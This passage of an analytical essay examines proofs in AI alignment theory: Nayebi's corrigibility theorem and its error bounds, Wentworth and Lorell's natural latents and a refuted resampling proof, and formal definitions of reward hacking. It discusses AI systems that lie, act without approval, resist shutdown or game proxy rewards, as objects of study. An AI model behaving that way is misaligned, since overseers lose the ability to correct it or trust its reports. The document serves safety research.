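| U₄, low impact | 0 if prospects for a set of other goals are unchanged, otherwise down to −1 |
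| U₅, task | Ordinary usefulness, between −B and B |

The robot maximises α₁U₁ + … + α₅U₅, where each weight is smaller than the one before and the gaps are large enough. If B is 1 and any impact costs a full point, the weights 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 work. A robot that waits scores at least 7 − 4 − 3 − 1 = −1, even if it lies, has the maximum impact and fails at its task. A robot that acts without asking scores at most −7 + 4 + 1 = −2. Replacing any unapproved action with waiting therefore gains at least 1 point. Similarly, telling the truth beats lying by at least 3 points, and having no impact beats having one by at least 1. In a single round, an optimal robot always waits, whether the human is a toddler or an expert, and regardless of who has more information.

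The deference part of this theorem is close to circular. Nayebi's robot waits because waiting earns more than anything else could, whereas Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived deference from premises that don't mention it. The theorem's proof that the five parts are compatible and its claims about errors have more content.

Human judgement is still necessary, but its role is now to guarantee a benefit. In Nayebi's example, the action is worth −2, shutdown is worth −1 and the human approves everything. The robot is perfectly corrigible, yet the result is −2. Nayebi therefore adds two conditions. The human must switch the robot off whenever she has reason to expect the action to be worse than shutdown, and shutdown itself must not be harmful on average.

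Nayebi also gives a proof that corrigibility should be impossible for an agent with a single reward. In the proof, the agent can permanently replace its rewards with a larger constant, and it always does. But a weighted sum of five parts is also a single reward, so the same argument would apply to it if the agent had that option. The positive theorems avoid this because their score always depends on what actually happened in the game, so splitting the score into parts is not enough by itself.

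### How much error the guarantee allows

Suppose the robot has learned its score from data, and the learned score is within ε_model of the true one in every possible history. Suppose also that its plan falls short of the best plan by at most ε_ctrl. In a single round, the probability that the robot acts without approval, lies or has an avoidable impact is then at most

C·(ε_ctrl + 4ε_model),

where C is the sum of the reciprocals of the three margins. With the weights above, C is 1 + 1/3 + 1 = 7/3. If both errors are 0.01, the bound is about 12%.

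The theorem requires a limit on the score's error "in every possible history", which means a limit on the worst case, but Nayebi's abstract refers to mean-squared error, which is an average. Suppose that the learned score reverses the sign of the deference part in one history out of 10,000, like Carey's bug on a smaller scale. The score is then off by 14 in that history. Its mean-squared error is only about 0.02, but ε_model is 14, so the bound on the failure probability is far above 1 and therefore uninformative.

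The extension to many rounds has a more serious problem. The proof assumes that one action could change every later reward by the maximum amount. With a discount rate of γ, each margin must therefore exceed k = 2γ/(1 − γ) times the largest possible score in one round. Nayebi says that, in the most favourable case, a suitable choice of weights achieves this if γ is below 1/3. But raising a lower weight forces up the higher ones, which increases the largest possible score. The margins and the order of the weights require α₂, α₃ and α₄ each to be at least k times the sum of the first four weights, and α₁ to be at least 2k times that sum. Adding these up gives 5k ≤ 1, so γ can be at most 1/11.

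For larger γ, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards. Clipping each round's score to between −c and c limits the margin to 2c, but later rewards can still change by up to 2cγ/(1 − γ), so the condition still fails for any γ of 1/2 or more. The bound on the failure probability also includes the sum 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + …, with one term per round. Even at γ = 1/11, this sum multiplies the errors by 133 over three rounds and by about 2.6 billion over ten.

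These numbers reflect a cautious proof and don't show that the robot would fail. A tighter argument may be possible because the first four parts judge one round at a time. Suppose the robot can always get full marks on them in the next round, whatever it did before. Then an action now can affect only its later task rewards, which a designer can make as small as necessary by reducing α₅. This assumption would be a new condition taken from a step of the proof.

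This feature also helps with a general objection to strict priorities. An agent that ranks its goals strictly considers the second only when its options tie exactly on the first, and over a long and uncertain future they hardly ever tie. Ties are common if the first goal is only to wait for approval in this round. But the designer must then train a system that plans far ahead for its task while considering only the current round for safety, and the theorem doesn't show how to do that.

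The multi-round guarantee that the human benefits is weaker still. Nayebi's bound requires the average task value, given safe behaviour, to be at least B in every round. B is the highest possible value, so the task would have to go perfectly every time, and the formula would then allow no error.

A designer who wants to use the single-round result must supply an accurate score for each part. For example, Nayebi suggests scoring deference by the probability that a language model assigns to a stop token, and truthfulness by fact-checking against retrieved documents. Nayebi notes that the existing signals for honesty and low impact work for chats of about 4,000 tokens, and that agents working for hours will need richer data. The multi-round theorem also assumes that any agent the robot creates inherits the same five parts. If an attacker rewrites those parts, no general procedure can decide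 whether the resulting agent will ever misbehave, though a check over a limited number of steps is feasible.

### Whether more conditions make a better theorem

Garber and colleagues' revision of the theorem by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues is the clearest case of lemma-incorporation so far, clearer than those for power-seeking and coherence. The new condition comes from the line of the proof that assumed a fully informed human, and Garber and colleagues state that the original conclusion fails without this condition. It explains the file example and extends the theorem to humans who don't know everything. The only loss is that the theorem no longer proves that the robot strictly prefers to wait, only that there is an optimal arrangement in which it does.

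The other changes fit that label less well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues allowed for human error before anyone else objected. Carey identified an assumption that nobody can check and proposed building something else. Nayebi changed the robot's objective, so the result is a new theorem about a different agent. Some of the assumptions that once supported the claim about deference now support the claim about benefit.

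The original argument now depends on at least six conditions: the human errs less often than the robot, beliefs about the reward are correct, the robot has no relevant private information, feedback is free, the game lasts a single round, and the human and robot share a payoff. Someone who is 90% sure of each condition, and treats them as independent, can be only about 53% sure that all six hold. If any of them fails, the robot may still defer, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it.

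The longer list of conditions is better for design work. Engineers could do little with "make the machine uncertain", but they can use the conditions to look for specific faults, such as overconfidence or a message that the robot has no way to send. The theorem is now less useful as support for the informal claim, because the conditions tend to fail as robots become more capable. A more capable robot will usually be surer of its judgement and know more that the human doesn't.

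## Changing the measure of error: natural latents

One of Carey's robots predicted every order correctly but still did harm once it acted alone, because its model did not distinguish good actions from bad ones. To serve people, a robot needs concepts that match theirs. John Wentworth and David Lorell, who also wrote the toy coherence theorem, have been trying to prove under what conditions one agent can translate another's concepts into its own. They published a proof in August 2025, and Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood refuted it about two months later. The proof failed at an approximation, and the first repair changed what "approximately" meant.

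### When one agent can translate another's concepts

A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses to explain observations without observing it directly. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a model of a container of gas. They observe two separate chunks of the gas, X₁ and X₂, and Alice explains what she sees with a latent Λ, the temperature. Temperature meets two conditions, at least approximately:

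- Mediation: to someone who knows Λ, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
- Redundancy: either chunk alone is enough to work out Λ.

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) call a latent natural if it satisfies both mediation (X₁ and X₂ are independent given the latent) and redundancy (X₁ alone determines the latent, and so does X₂). Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and Bob's latent satisfies mediation. If Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of Bob's, because X₁ and X₂ both contain the information in Alice's latent, and Bob's latent contains all the information they share.

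Only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ as his latent, since X₁ trivially mediates between itself and X₂, or he could use X₂. Alice's latent therefore has to be a function of each alone.

The informal claim is that agents who predict the same world can translate one another's natural concepts. Wentworth and Lorell hope this will help explain why children learn words from a few examples and why separately trained neural networks seem to develop similar internal representations. It might also let people check that one of their concepts has a counterpart inside an AI system.

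In practice the conditions hold only approximately, and we need some way to measure the error. Let H(Λ|X₁) be the average number of bits that someone who knows X₁ still lacks about Λ, and let I(A;B|C) be the average number of bits that A reveals about B to someone who already knows C. Wentworth and Lorell define the errors of a latent as

I(X₁;X₂|Λ) for mediation, and H(Λ|X₁) and H(Λ|X₂) for redundancy.

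In the worked example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. Given the second batch, the average uncertainty about the first batch's majority is 0.058 bits. The bias mediates perfectly between the batches, and the theorem implies that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

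However many times Carol flips the coin, she never learns its bias exactly, so the bias fails the redundancy condition above. It does meet a weaker condition, that I(Λ;X₂|X₁) and I(Λ;X₁|X₂) are both small. This means that one batch of flips reveals nearly as much about the bias as two batches do. Latents that meet the weaker condition are called stochastic, and those that meet the stronger one are called deterministic. Every deterministic natural latent is also stochastic.

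The translation theorem needs deterministic latents, but many plausible examples are stochastic. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, so does a deterministic one with comparable error, and they offered a $500 bounty for a proof in April 2025. The conjecture is easy to prove when all the errors are zero. The possible values of X₁ and X₂ then fall into separate blocks, and X₁ and X₂ are independent within each block. The block's label is a deterministic natural latent, and anything else in a stochastic latent is noise. The hard part is proving that when the stochastic latent's errors are small but not zero, the deterministic latent's errors are small too.

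### Two measures of difference

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a distribution P to a distribution Q is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log₂[P(x)/Q(x)].

It is the average cost, in bits, of expecting Q when the truth is P. The order matters, because the average runs over what happens under P. The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence instead compares both distributions with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

JS(P, Q) = ½D(P‖M) + ½D(Q‖M).

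This equals the information a single draw gives about which of the two distributions it came from, if each was equally likely, so it is at most 1 bit.

A fair coin and a loaded coin that hardly ever lands heads show how much the measures can differ:

| Loaded coin's chance of heads | D(fair‖loaded) | D(loaded‖fair) | JS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.0 bits | 0.99 bits | 0.31 bits |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 9.0 bits | 1.0 bits | 0.31 bits |

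Someone who expects the loaded coin and gets the fair one incurs a large penalty for every head. The penalty grows as the probability they gave to heads shrinks, while the JS divergence hardly changes.

The mediation and redundancy errors are all KL divergences. For example, I(Λ;X₂|X₁) is the divergence from the true distribution to one in which Λ depends only on X₁.

### The August theorem and its counterexample

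The August proof begins by resampling the latent. Take a Λ whose stochastic redundancy errors are both at most ε. Look only at X₂, and draw a new value Λ′ from the probabilities that X₂ gives for Λ. Since Λ′ depends on X₂ alone, I(Λ′;X₁|X₂) is exactly 0. Wentworth and Lorell claimed that the other redundancy error is also limited:

I(Λ′;X₂|X₁) ≤ 9ε.

Their argument had three steps:

1. Replace Λ with a variable that equals Λ with probability p and is otherwise blank. This multiplies every error by p, so it is enough to prove the claim for tiny errors.
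2. For tiny errors, KL divergence is approximately 2Σ(√P − √Q)², in natural-logarithm units. The sum is the squared Hellinger distance, which behaves like ordinary distance in geometry.
3. Three short hops connect the two distributions in question. Each is at most √(ε/2) long, so the whole trip is at most three times that. Squaring the 3 gives the 9.

Gillen and Harwood found that the second step fails. If δ is √P − √Q at some outcome, the approximation keeps the term in δ² and drops later terms, beginning with one proportional to δ³/√P. Dropping them would be safe if P stayed fixed while δ shrank, but the first step makes the errors small by making every value of Λ rarer, so √P and δ shrink together. Wentworth and Lorell replied at first that the cubic term might still go to zero. It does, but the quadratic term goes to zero just as fast, so the cubic term never becomes negligible relative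 to it.

For instance, suppose an outcome has probability z under P and z/10,000 under Q. For small z, the KL divergence is about 8.2z and the approximation gives about 2.0z. The approximation remains too low by a factor of about four as z shrinks.

Gillen and Harwood also had a numerical counterexample in which the error grew more than tenfold, so the conclusion itself was false, not just a step in the proof. They later found a family of cases in which the error grows by an arbitrarily large factor, so no larger constant could replace the 9.

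The effect also appears in a simpler example with two sensors that each read 0 or 1. Half the time both read 1, and otherwise both read 0, except that once in a million readings the first reads 0 and the second reads 1. Let Λ be 0 when the first sensor reads 0, and the result of a fair coin toss (0 or 1) when it reads 1.

Λ depends only on the first sensor, so I(Λ;X₂|X₁) is 0. Someone who watches only the second sensor expects a coin toss on the odd readings, but Λ is 0 there. This mistake adds 1 bit of error per odd reading, so ε is about a millionth of a bit. When we resample from the second sensor, Λ′ is a coin toss on the odd readings, but someone watching the first sensor thinks the chance of a 1 is one in a million. According to the coin table, this mistake adds 9.0 bits per odd reading. Ordinary readings add a little more, and the total is about 9.7 millionths of a bit, which is over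 the limit of 9ε. If the odd readings occur once in a billion, the total is about 14.7ε.

Resampling has reversed the order of the comparison. Before it, the truth was certain and the observer expected a coin toss. After it, the truth is a coin toss and the observer is almost certain. (The theorem assumed that every combination of values has some positive probability, but replacing the zeros in this example with tiny probabilities hardly changes the figures.)

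Wentworth and Lorell had already found similar counterexamples in their own numerical searches and had attributed them to rounding errors. Gillen at first thought the same about his, and spent a full day looking for a bug in his code. In Lakatos's terms this was monster-adjustment, since it redescribed the counterexample as a fault in the arithmetic. The guess was reasonable because the violations involved extremely small probabilities, where such faults do occur. Gillen and Harwood ruled out rounding error by recalculating with software that keeps many more digits.

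### What the September paper lost

The resampling theorem was a step towards a larger one, which *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* announced the same month. ("∃" means "there exists".) That proof starts from the resampled latent and improves it until no error can fall without another rising. Latents optimised this way have a structure that allows some of their values to be merged, after which X₂ determines the latent exactly. In the comments, one author called the resampling step "load bearing", because without it, optimised latents often lacked this structure.

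The sensors are therefore a global counterexample to the resampling theorem but at most a local counterexample to the larger theorem, which no longer had a proof but might still have been true.

The translation paper came out in September, between the announcement and the refutation, but the refutation does not affect its theorems. In the paper, Wentworth and Lorell define redundancy by H(Λ|X₁) and H(Λ|X₂), and their proofs combine mediation and redundancy directly, without resampling.

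The refutation removed the reason for thinking those theorems covered enough cases. A companion post, also called *Natural Latents*, explains that an earlier version of the paper used stochastic latents, which gave weaker guarantees with an "ugly and confusing caveat". The August result seemed to allow a switch to deterministic latents "without sacrificing generality", but an update in the post reports a fatal flaw in the proof. After October the paper's theorems still held for any deterministic natural latent, but nobody knew whether something like the bias of Carol's coin had a deterministic counterpart with comparable error.

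### The repair with Jensen–Shannon divergence

At the end of October, Lorell published a proof that resampling does preserve naturality if JS divergence measures the errors. Let ε₁ be the error from treating Λ as dependent on X₁ alone, ε₂ the error from treating it as dependent on X₂ alone, and ε_med the mediation error, all in JS terms. After resampling from X₂, ε₂ becomes 0, and the other two errors are at most

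(2√ε₂ + √ε₁)² for redundancy, and (2√ε₂ + √ε_med)² for mediation.

If all three errors start at ε, both limits are again 9ε. The square root of JS divergence obeys the triangle inequality (a detour is never shorter than the direct route), so Lorell could add up the hops without first making the errors tiny. With the sensors, the redundancy error grows by a factor of about 1.8, and making the odd readings rarer does not raise it much. The formula allows a factor of 4.

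Another repair kept KL divergence. Wentworth and Lorell resampled Λ from one variable, then resampled the result from the other, and proved that the divergence *from the original distribution* to the resulting one is at most the sum of the two original redundancy errors. This divergence is averaged over the original distribution, so the 9-bit penalty never arises. But the August argument required a bound on the errors of the resampled latent itself, which this result doesn't provide.

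Gillen and Harwood had found the broken step, so lemma-incorporation was possible. Wentworth and Lorell recognised the missing condition, that P and Q must stay close in *ratio* at every outcome. A theorem with that condition would exclude the sensors, but it would also lose much of its generality, because it would exclude any case where one distribution gives a rare outcome a far lower probability than the other does.

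Lorell's repair instead gave "approximately" a new meaning under which the counterexamples no longer count. This resembles monster-barring, but he first said that Gillen and Harwood had shown the earlier claim was wrong, and he stated the new measure as part of the new claim. The new measure is also connected to the failed proof, whose third step is valid without the second and establishes the factor of 9 for squared Hellinger distance. Deleting the faulty second step would have left a true theorem about a different measure, and JS divergence has the same useful property.

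On balance, this redefinition is better than most monster-barring because it is openly declared and guided by the proof. Its weakness is that JS divergence was chosen mainly because the theorem holds for it. Lorell acknowledged this, writing that he wanted a more solid justification and wasn't sure whether to move the rest of the theory to the new measure.

### What the new measure gives up

JS divergence can't exceed 1 bit, so a rare error adds little to it, however large the error is. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are random million-bit files that are identical 1% of the time and otherwise independent. An empty latent, which models the files as always independent, has a mediation error of about 10,000 bits under KL divergence, because 1% of the time the files share a million bits that the latent doesn't capture. Under JS divergence, the error is 0.005 bits.

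Another latent for the same files records their shared content when they are identical and is blank otherwise. It is also natural under the JS measure, with stochastic redundancy errors below 0.015 bits. So two latents can both be natural for the same distribution even though one is empty and the other contains 10,000 bits on average. Under the original measure, translation is possible because any two natural latents reveal each other up to a small number of bits, but the JS measure does not guarantee this.

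The September proofs also use the fact that KL divergence splits into a sum with one term for each variable and turns the deterministic redundancy condition into a statement about entropy. JS divergence does neither as neatly. Wentworth and Lorell also stayed with KL divergence because they hoped to connect their theory to thermodynamics, which would need limits stated in the usual units of information.

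### A deterministic latent after all

When the counterexample appeared, Wentworth and Lorell thought it was over 80% likely to be a fatal flaw for much of their theory. Gillen was more hopeful. He searched for a distribution whose best deterministic latent was much worse than its best stochastic one, but never found a gap larger than a factor of two.

He and Harwood then noticed that two simple deterministic latents are always available. A latent that copies one variable has a total error of H(X₂|X₁) or H(X₁|X₂), depending on which one is copied. A constant latent has no redundancy error and a mediation error of I(X₁;X₂). In one family of distributions they tested, the best deterministic latent was almost exactly the better of these two. It copied a variable when the correlation was strong and was constant when it was weak. The conjecture would follow if they could show that no stochastic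 latent does much better than these simple ones.

In August 2026, Lorell announced a proof of the conjecture. He had worked on it for about a month with language models, writing it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. It applies to any two variables with finitely many values. For some function Γ of the two variables and every stochastic latent Λ,

I(X₁;X₂|Γ) + H(Γ|X₁) + H(Γ|X₂) ≤ C · [I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + I(Λ;X₂|X₁) + I(Λ;X₁|X₂)].

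C is the same for all distributions. The errors here are the original KL errors, so the larger goal could be reached without changing the measure of error. The resampling theorem is still false as Wentworth and Lorell first stated it.

The first proof had C = 1771. Contributors have since lowered C to 96. One of them reports a proof that it can't be lower than 1.948, and has also extended the result to more than two variables, with a limit that depends on the number of variables.

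The size of C matters because a constant latent is always available. If two variables share 1,000 bits, a constant latent has a total error of 1,000 bits. With C = 1771, the theorem improves on this only if the stochastic latent's total error is below 0.56 bits. With C = 96, the threshold is about 10 bits.

Language models wrote the proof, which is some reason to worry. Lean guarantees that the proof establishes the formal statement, but that statement might differ from the one people had in mind. The result still looks secure, because another researcher had independently written the conjecture in Lean by hand before the announcement, and then used Lorell's files to prove that version too.

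So far, though, nobody has learned much from the proof, whereas Seidel discovered uniform convergence by reading Cauchy's argument. Lorell declined to write the proof out in prose because it was too ugly, and he would still like a constructive one. One commenter asked whether the conjecture lacks a short proof because some intermediate theory is missing, and Lorell had no idea.

The theorem also limits only the *total* error. A researcher following the work wanted a stronger version, in which the deterministic latent must mediate at least as well as the stochastic one. Another commenter posted a counterexample written by an AI model, Claude Opus 5. X₁ is a fair coin toss, and X₂ is a copy of it that is wrong 10% of the time. The stochastic latent reveals X₁ one time in ten and is otherwise blank. Its mediation error is 0.478 bits, and its redundancy errors add up to 0.047 bits. A constant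 latent mediates worse, with an error of 0.531 bits, so it doesn't qualify. Every other deterministic latent has at least 0.469 bits of redundancy error, ten times as much as the stochastic one, and this factor grows without limit as the stochastic latent reveals X₁ less often. Yet the constant latent's total error is only slightly higher than the stochastic latent's, at 0.531 bits against 0.525. The researcher accepted that the stronger version was false and began looking for a weaker one.

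### Agents who agree only approximately

All these results concern a single distribution. The translation theorem requires Alice and Bob to give exactly the same probability to every observation of X₁ and X₂, which two separately trained networks will hardly ever do. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, a post from 2024, shows that this requirement can't be relaxed to "nearly the same" if KL divergence measures the disagreement.

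In the example, a channel carries a million random bits, with X₁ as the input and X₂ as the output. Alice is almost certain that the channel works, so that X₂ equals X₁, but she assigns probability 2⁻⁵⁰ to its being broken, so that X₂ is unrelated noise. Bob has these probabilities reversed. X₁ is a natural latent for Alice and contains a million bits, while an empty latent, which contains none, is natural for Bob. Each latent has an error of about a billionth of a bit under that person's beliefs.

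The KL divergence between their beliefs is only about 50 bits in either direction, because 50 bits of evidence would persuade either of them of the other's view. In more extreme versions, with a divergence of 100 bits, the latents can differ by 2⁹⁰ bits while their errors stay near a thousandth of a bit. Therefore, no useful theorem can bound the difference between latents by the KL divergence between the agents' beliefs.

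Fifty bits is small only by comparison with a million. The post calls the two distributions "intuitively, very different" and suggests that another measure might be better. By JS divergence, Alice and Bob are almost 1 bit apart, which is the maximum, because a single transmission nearly always shows which of them is right. But switching to JS divergence would not fix the theorem. Suppose Alice thinks the two random files from the earlier example are identical 1% of the time, while Bob thinks they are always independent. Their beliefs are only 0.005 bits apart by JS divergence, but by the original KL standard, Alice's natural latent is the shared content, which averages 10,000 bits, and Bob's is empty.

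Another response is to choose the latents more carefully. Resampling gives Alice a latent that usually contains X₁ but occasionally noise, and Bob one that usually contains noise but occasionally real data. Their latents still differ by about a million bits, but the two agents would now agree, to within about 100 bits on average, on what each value of a latent implies about the channel. An addition to *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* proves a general bound for latents of this kind, but the bound worsens as the number of variables grows, and the post calls it mediocre. A third proposal is to assume one true distribution that both agents are trying to model.

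Some commenters questioned whether robustness is desirable. A short scientific paper contains far less information than a brain, but it can change how researchers think about the brain. Two people who disagree on such a scientific question *should* have different concepts. A sensible agent might also keep both concepts and assign a probability to each, instead of deriving one latent from the mixture.

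Others doubted that real training sets differ in the way that Alice's and Bob's beliefs do. This doubt seems justified for anything the training data cover well. If the channel is either permanently working or permanently broken, one transmission that arrives intact is overwhelming evidence that it works, and Bob will come to agree with Alice. Networks trained on similar data should therefore agree about connections that appear often. The counterexample is a greater threat where the data are thin, for example when one network was trained on a few cases of a connection and another on none. People would be especially likely to need a translation there, to find out how a system interprets a situation that its training hardly covered.

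## Changing the policy set or the definition: reward hacking

Wentworth and Lorell changed a measure of error because a theorem was false. The main theorem about reward hacking is true, but researchers have changed its terms because it implies that almost every reward function anyone could write down is hackable.

A system hacks its reward when it optimises the reward its designers managed to specify (the proxy) but scores poorly on the one that reflects what they wanted (the true reward). In one racing game, a boat went round in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the track. The informal claim is that any imperfect reward can be hacked.

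### A strict definition and its consequence

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, set out to say when a proxy is safe. Let T(π) be the total true reward that a policy π collects on average, with later rewards discounted, and let P(π) be the same for the proxy. The two rewards are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains some π and π′ with

P(π′) > P(π) and T(π′) < T(π).

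So at least one change of policy raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. The definition doesn't depend on how likely training is to make that change, because nobody can reliably predict which policies a training run will pass through.

A pair of rewards is unhackable in two uninteresting cases. Either one of the rewards is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy in the set the same score, or the two are equivalent, meaning that they rank all the policies in the same order. The hope was for a simpler proxy in between, which would give equal scores to some policies that the true reward ranks differently but would never reverse their order.

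Such proxies exist for a robot that cleans some of three rooms, where each clean room is truly worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because raising it means cleaning at least one more of those two rooms, which makes up for any loss from leaving the kitchen dirty. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen.

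Skalse and colleagues prove that this hope fails for most sets of policies. If a set of policies contains an open set, any two rewards that are unhackable and non-trivial on it are equivalent. A set contains an open set if it includes some policy and every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to that policy's.

The proof uses visit counts, which are like the visit distributions in the power-seeking theorems but have an entry for each action in each state. A policy's value is again a weighted sum of them. For any policy inside the open set, the visit counts that earn the same true reward as the policy form a flat surface, and those that earn the same proxy reward form another. If the surfaces cross, some points between them have higher proxy reward but lower true reward than the policy, and a lemma guarantees that nearby points belong to policies in the set. The two rewards in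 an unhackable pair must therefore have the same surface and increase on the same side of it. Because values are linear in visit counts, the two rewards then rank all policies the same way.

There was no reward hacking in the cleaning robot example because the robot either cleaned a room or didn't. If it can clean the attic half the time, that policy scores higher than cleaning only the kitchen on the proxy reward (0.5 to 0) but lower on the true reward (0.5 to 1).

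### Finite sets of policies

The result is reversed for finite policy sets. Skalse and colleagues state that whenever a finite set contains two policies with different visit counts, every reward has a non-trivial partner that is unhackable with it but not equivalent to it. To find the partner, they change the true reward continuously toward its negative and stop when a strict preference between two policies first becomes a tie, before any preference has reversed.

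Suppose an agent chooses once among three actions:

| Policy | True value | Proxy value |
|---|---|---|
| Always the first | 0 | 0 |
| Always the second | 1 | 0 |
| Always the third | 2 | 1 |
| First 75% of the time, third 25% | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The proxy doesn't reverse any pair among the first three policies, though it fails to distinguish the first from the second. But the mixture scores higher than the second policy on the proxy and has a lower true value. The same happens for any weight on the third action above 0 and below one half. Requiring nearly deterministic policies doesn't help, because an agent that takes the first action 99% of the time and the third 1% of the time still scores 0.01 on the proxy, compared with 0 for the second policy, and has a true value of only 0.02.

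The theorem for finite sets was also slightly wrong. With only two policies, a proxy can rank them the same way as the true reward, the opposite way, or equally. The pair of rewards is then equivalent, hackable or trivial, respectively, so the partner guaranteed by the theorem doesn't exist unless the true reward is itself trivial. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) traces the error to the proof, which needs a path from the true reward to its negative that avoids trivial rewards. The original version left some of the trivial rewards out. When all the visit counts lie on one line, every such path passes through a trivial reward. The corrected theorem therefore requires visit counts that don't all lie on one line, a condition that the three actions above meet.

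### Whether training can confine a network

Computers store a network's parameters with finite precision, so a network can implement only finitely many policies. The finite theorem applies to it, but is of little use. In the three-action example, the proxy can be scaled so that the first and third actions keep their true values of 0 and 2. If the agent can only follow the three pure policies, the proxy can give the second action any value from 0 to 2 without becoming hackable. If the agent can set its probabilities in steps of 1%, that value must lie between 0.990 and 1.010, and with steps of 0.1%, between 0.999 and 1.001. According to a forum summary of the original paper, *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, the finite result rests on a small perturbation of the true reward and is "unlikely to be very helpful in practice".

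If we treat the parameters as continuous instead, a large language model may fall outside both theorems. It can encounter far more contexts than it has parameters, so the policies it can represent form a lower-dimensional surface in the space of all policies, which contains no open set. Skalse and colleagues leave such sets largely uncharacterised, but they show that both outcomes are possible. In the three-action example, the pure third policy together with all mixtures of the first and second contains no reversal. Adding the mixtures of the first and third creates one. The outcome therefore depends on which changes the network can make, and we can't determine that by counting its parameters.

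Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) restrict those changes directly in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. They found that the direction of parameter updates shifts much more in training runs where a model learns to hack. They kept the updates within a subspace taken from clean runs, which delayed the use of shortcuts in experiments on mathematical reasoning. The subspace still contains a continuum of policies rather than a finite set, and delaying shortcuts does not guarantee that the model will never use them.

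*From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) has a theorem about a similar restriction on a planning model. The planner shares most of its network with a judge and an editor, and the theorem considers only changes to the shared part that leave the judge and editor unaffected. The most the planner can gain by hacking in one small step is then determined by the part of the hacking gradient that lies in the permitted directions. If the gradient is equally likely to point in any direction, as the theorem assumes, closing half the directions removes half of its squared length on average. But the gradient for a real shortcut has a specific direction, which may be one that remains open.

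Other theorems limit how far optimisation goes. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) considers policies on a curve controlled by one number. Under conditions that include a bounded reward, the true reward either moves in one direction along the curve or changes direction exactly once, so there is at most one point at which to stop. In the three-action example, raising the third action's probability while keeping the other two in proportion increases the true value throughout, even though the pair is hackable. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) shows that a capable enough agent that maximises a proxy causes a catastrophe unless an astronomical number of bits specifies the proxy. Yet for any number of bits, some proxy improves on the status quo if the agent's capabilities are limited enough.

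*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) instead favours policies whose reward changes little when their parameters change. Its robustness proof assumes normally distributed actions, but a language model picks tokens from a list.

The most complete positive result restricts what the reward has to govern. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), a model reports its confidence c in an answer and receives f(c) if the answer is right and g(c) if it is wrong. The paper characterises the unhackable schemes as those with

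f′(c) = (c − 1)·h(c) and g′(c) = c·h(c),

for a continuous function h that is never positive, along with a condition on starting values. If the answer is right with probability p, the average reward then changes at the rate h(c)·(c − p) as c rises. It never falls on the way up to p and never rises beyond p, so the model can't gain by misreporting. "Hackable" has a different sense here, and the result doesn't stop the model from raising its reward in other ways.

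The finite case is not quite a strategic withdrawal, because Skalse and colleagues know why the claim fails outside it. The proof of the negative theorem relies on nearby policies, which a finite set may not contain. But the finite case covers about as little as a strategic withdrawal would, since none of these training methods confines a network to a set as small as the three pure policies.

### Ignoring small reversals

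Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition is "arguably too strict" and suggest ignoring reversals below some size ε. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* works this out for world models, which an agent uses to predict the results of its actions. A wrong world model can reverse the ranking of two policies just as a wrong reward can, and the paper proves that on any set containing an open set, two non-trivial world models that aren't equivalent always do so. Now count a reversal only if both models see a difference of more than ε. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest amount by which the models' probabilities differ for any event after one action. No such reversal exists on any set of policies if

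1/(1 − γ) ≤ ½·[1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

The left-hand side is roughly the number of steps the agent looks ahead. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the limit is 11 steps. Reducing δ a hundredfold raises the limit only to 101. Unlike the finite theorem, this result allows continuous policies. But δ is a worst case over every state and action, so certifying it for a trained model has the same difficulty as Nayebi's bound on corrigibility.

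### Comparing with one reference policy

In the three-action example, the policy that maximises the proxy also maximises the true reward, yet the pair counts as hackable. For this reason, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) objects that hackability leaves open whether the resulting policy is beneficial, harmful or catastrophic. Skalse and colleagues had warned that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking, but later writers blur the two. For example, the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) credits Skalse and colleagues with defining hacking as the regime in which optimising the proxy strictly lowers true performance.

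That is closer to the replacement definition proposed in *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024). This definition starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving or a chatbot before reinforcement learning. A proxy must have a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy, and the proxy is hackable if an optimal policy for it does so. The older definition compares every pair of policies, whereas this one compares policies only with the base policy.

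Restricting the policy set can come close to changing the definition. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a repaired proxy is unhackable in the older sense, but only over a set of two policies, a reference policy and the best policy for the proxy. On that set, being unhackable amounts to the optimised policy being no worse than the reference. The paper also proves the corresponding result for the newer definition.

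Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a bound. Let ΔT and ΔP be the changes in average true and proxy reward when a new policy replaces the base policy, and let σ_T and σ_P be the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy. Then

ΔT/σ_T ≥ (1/r)·[ΔP/σ_P − √((1 − r²)·χ²)].

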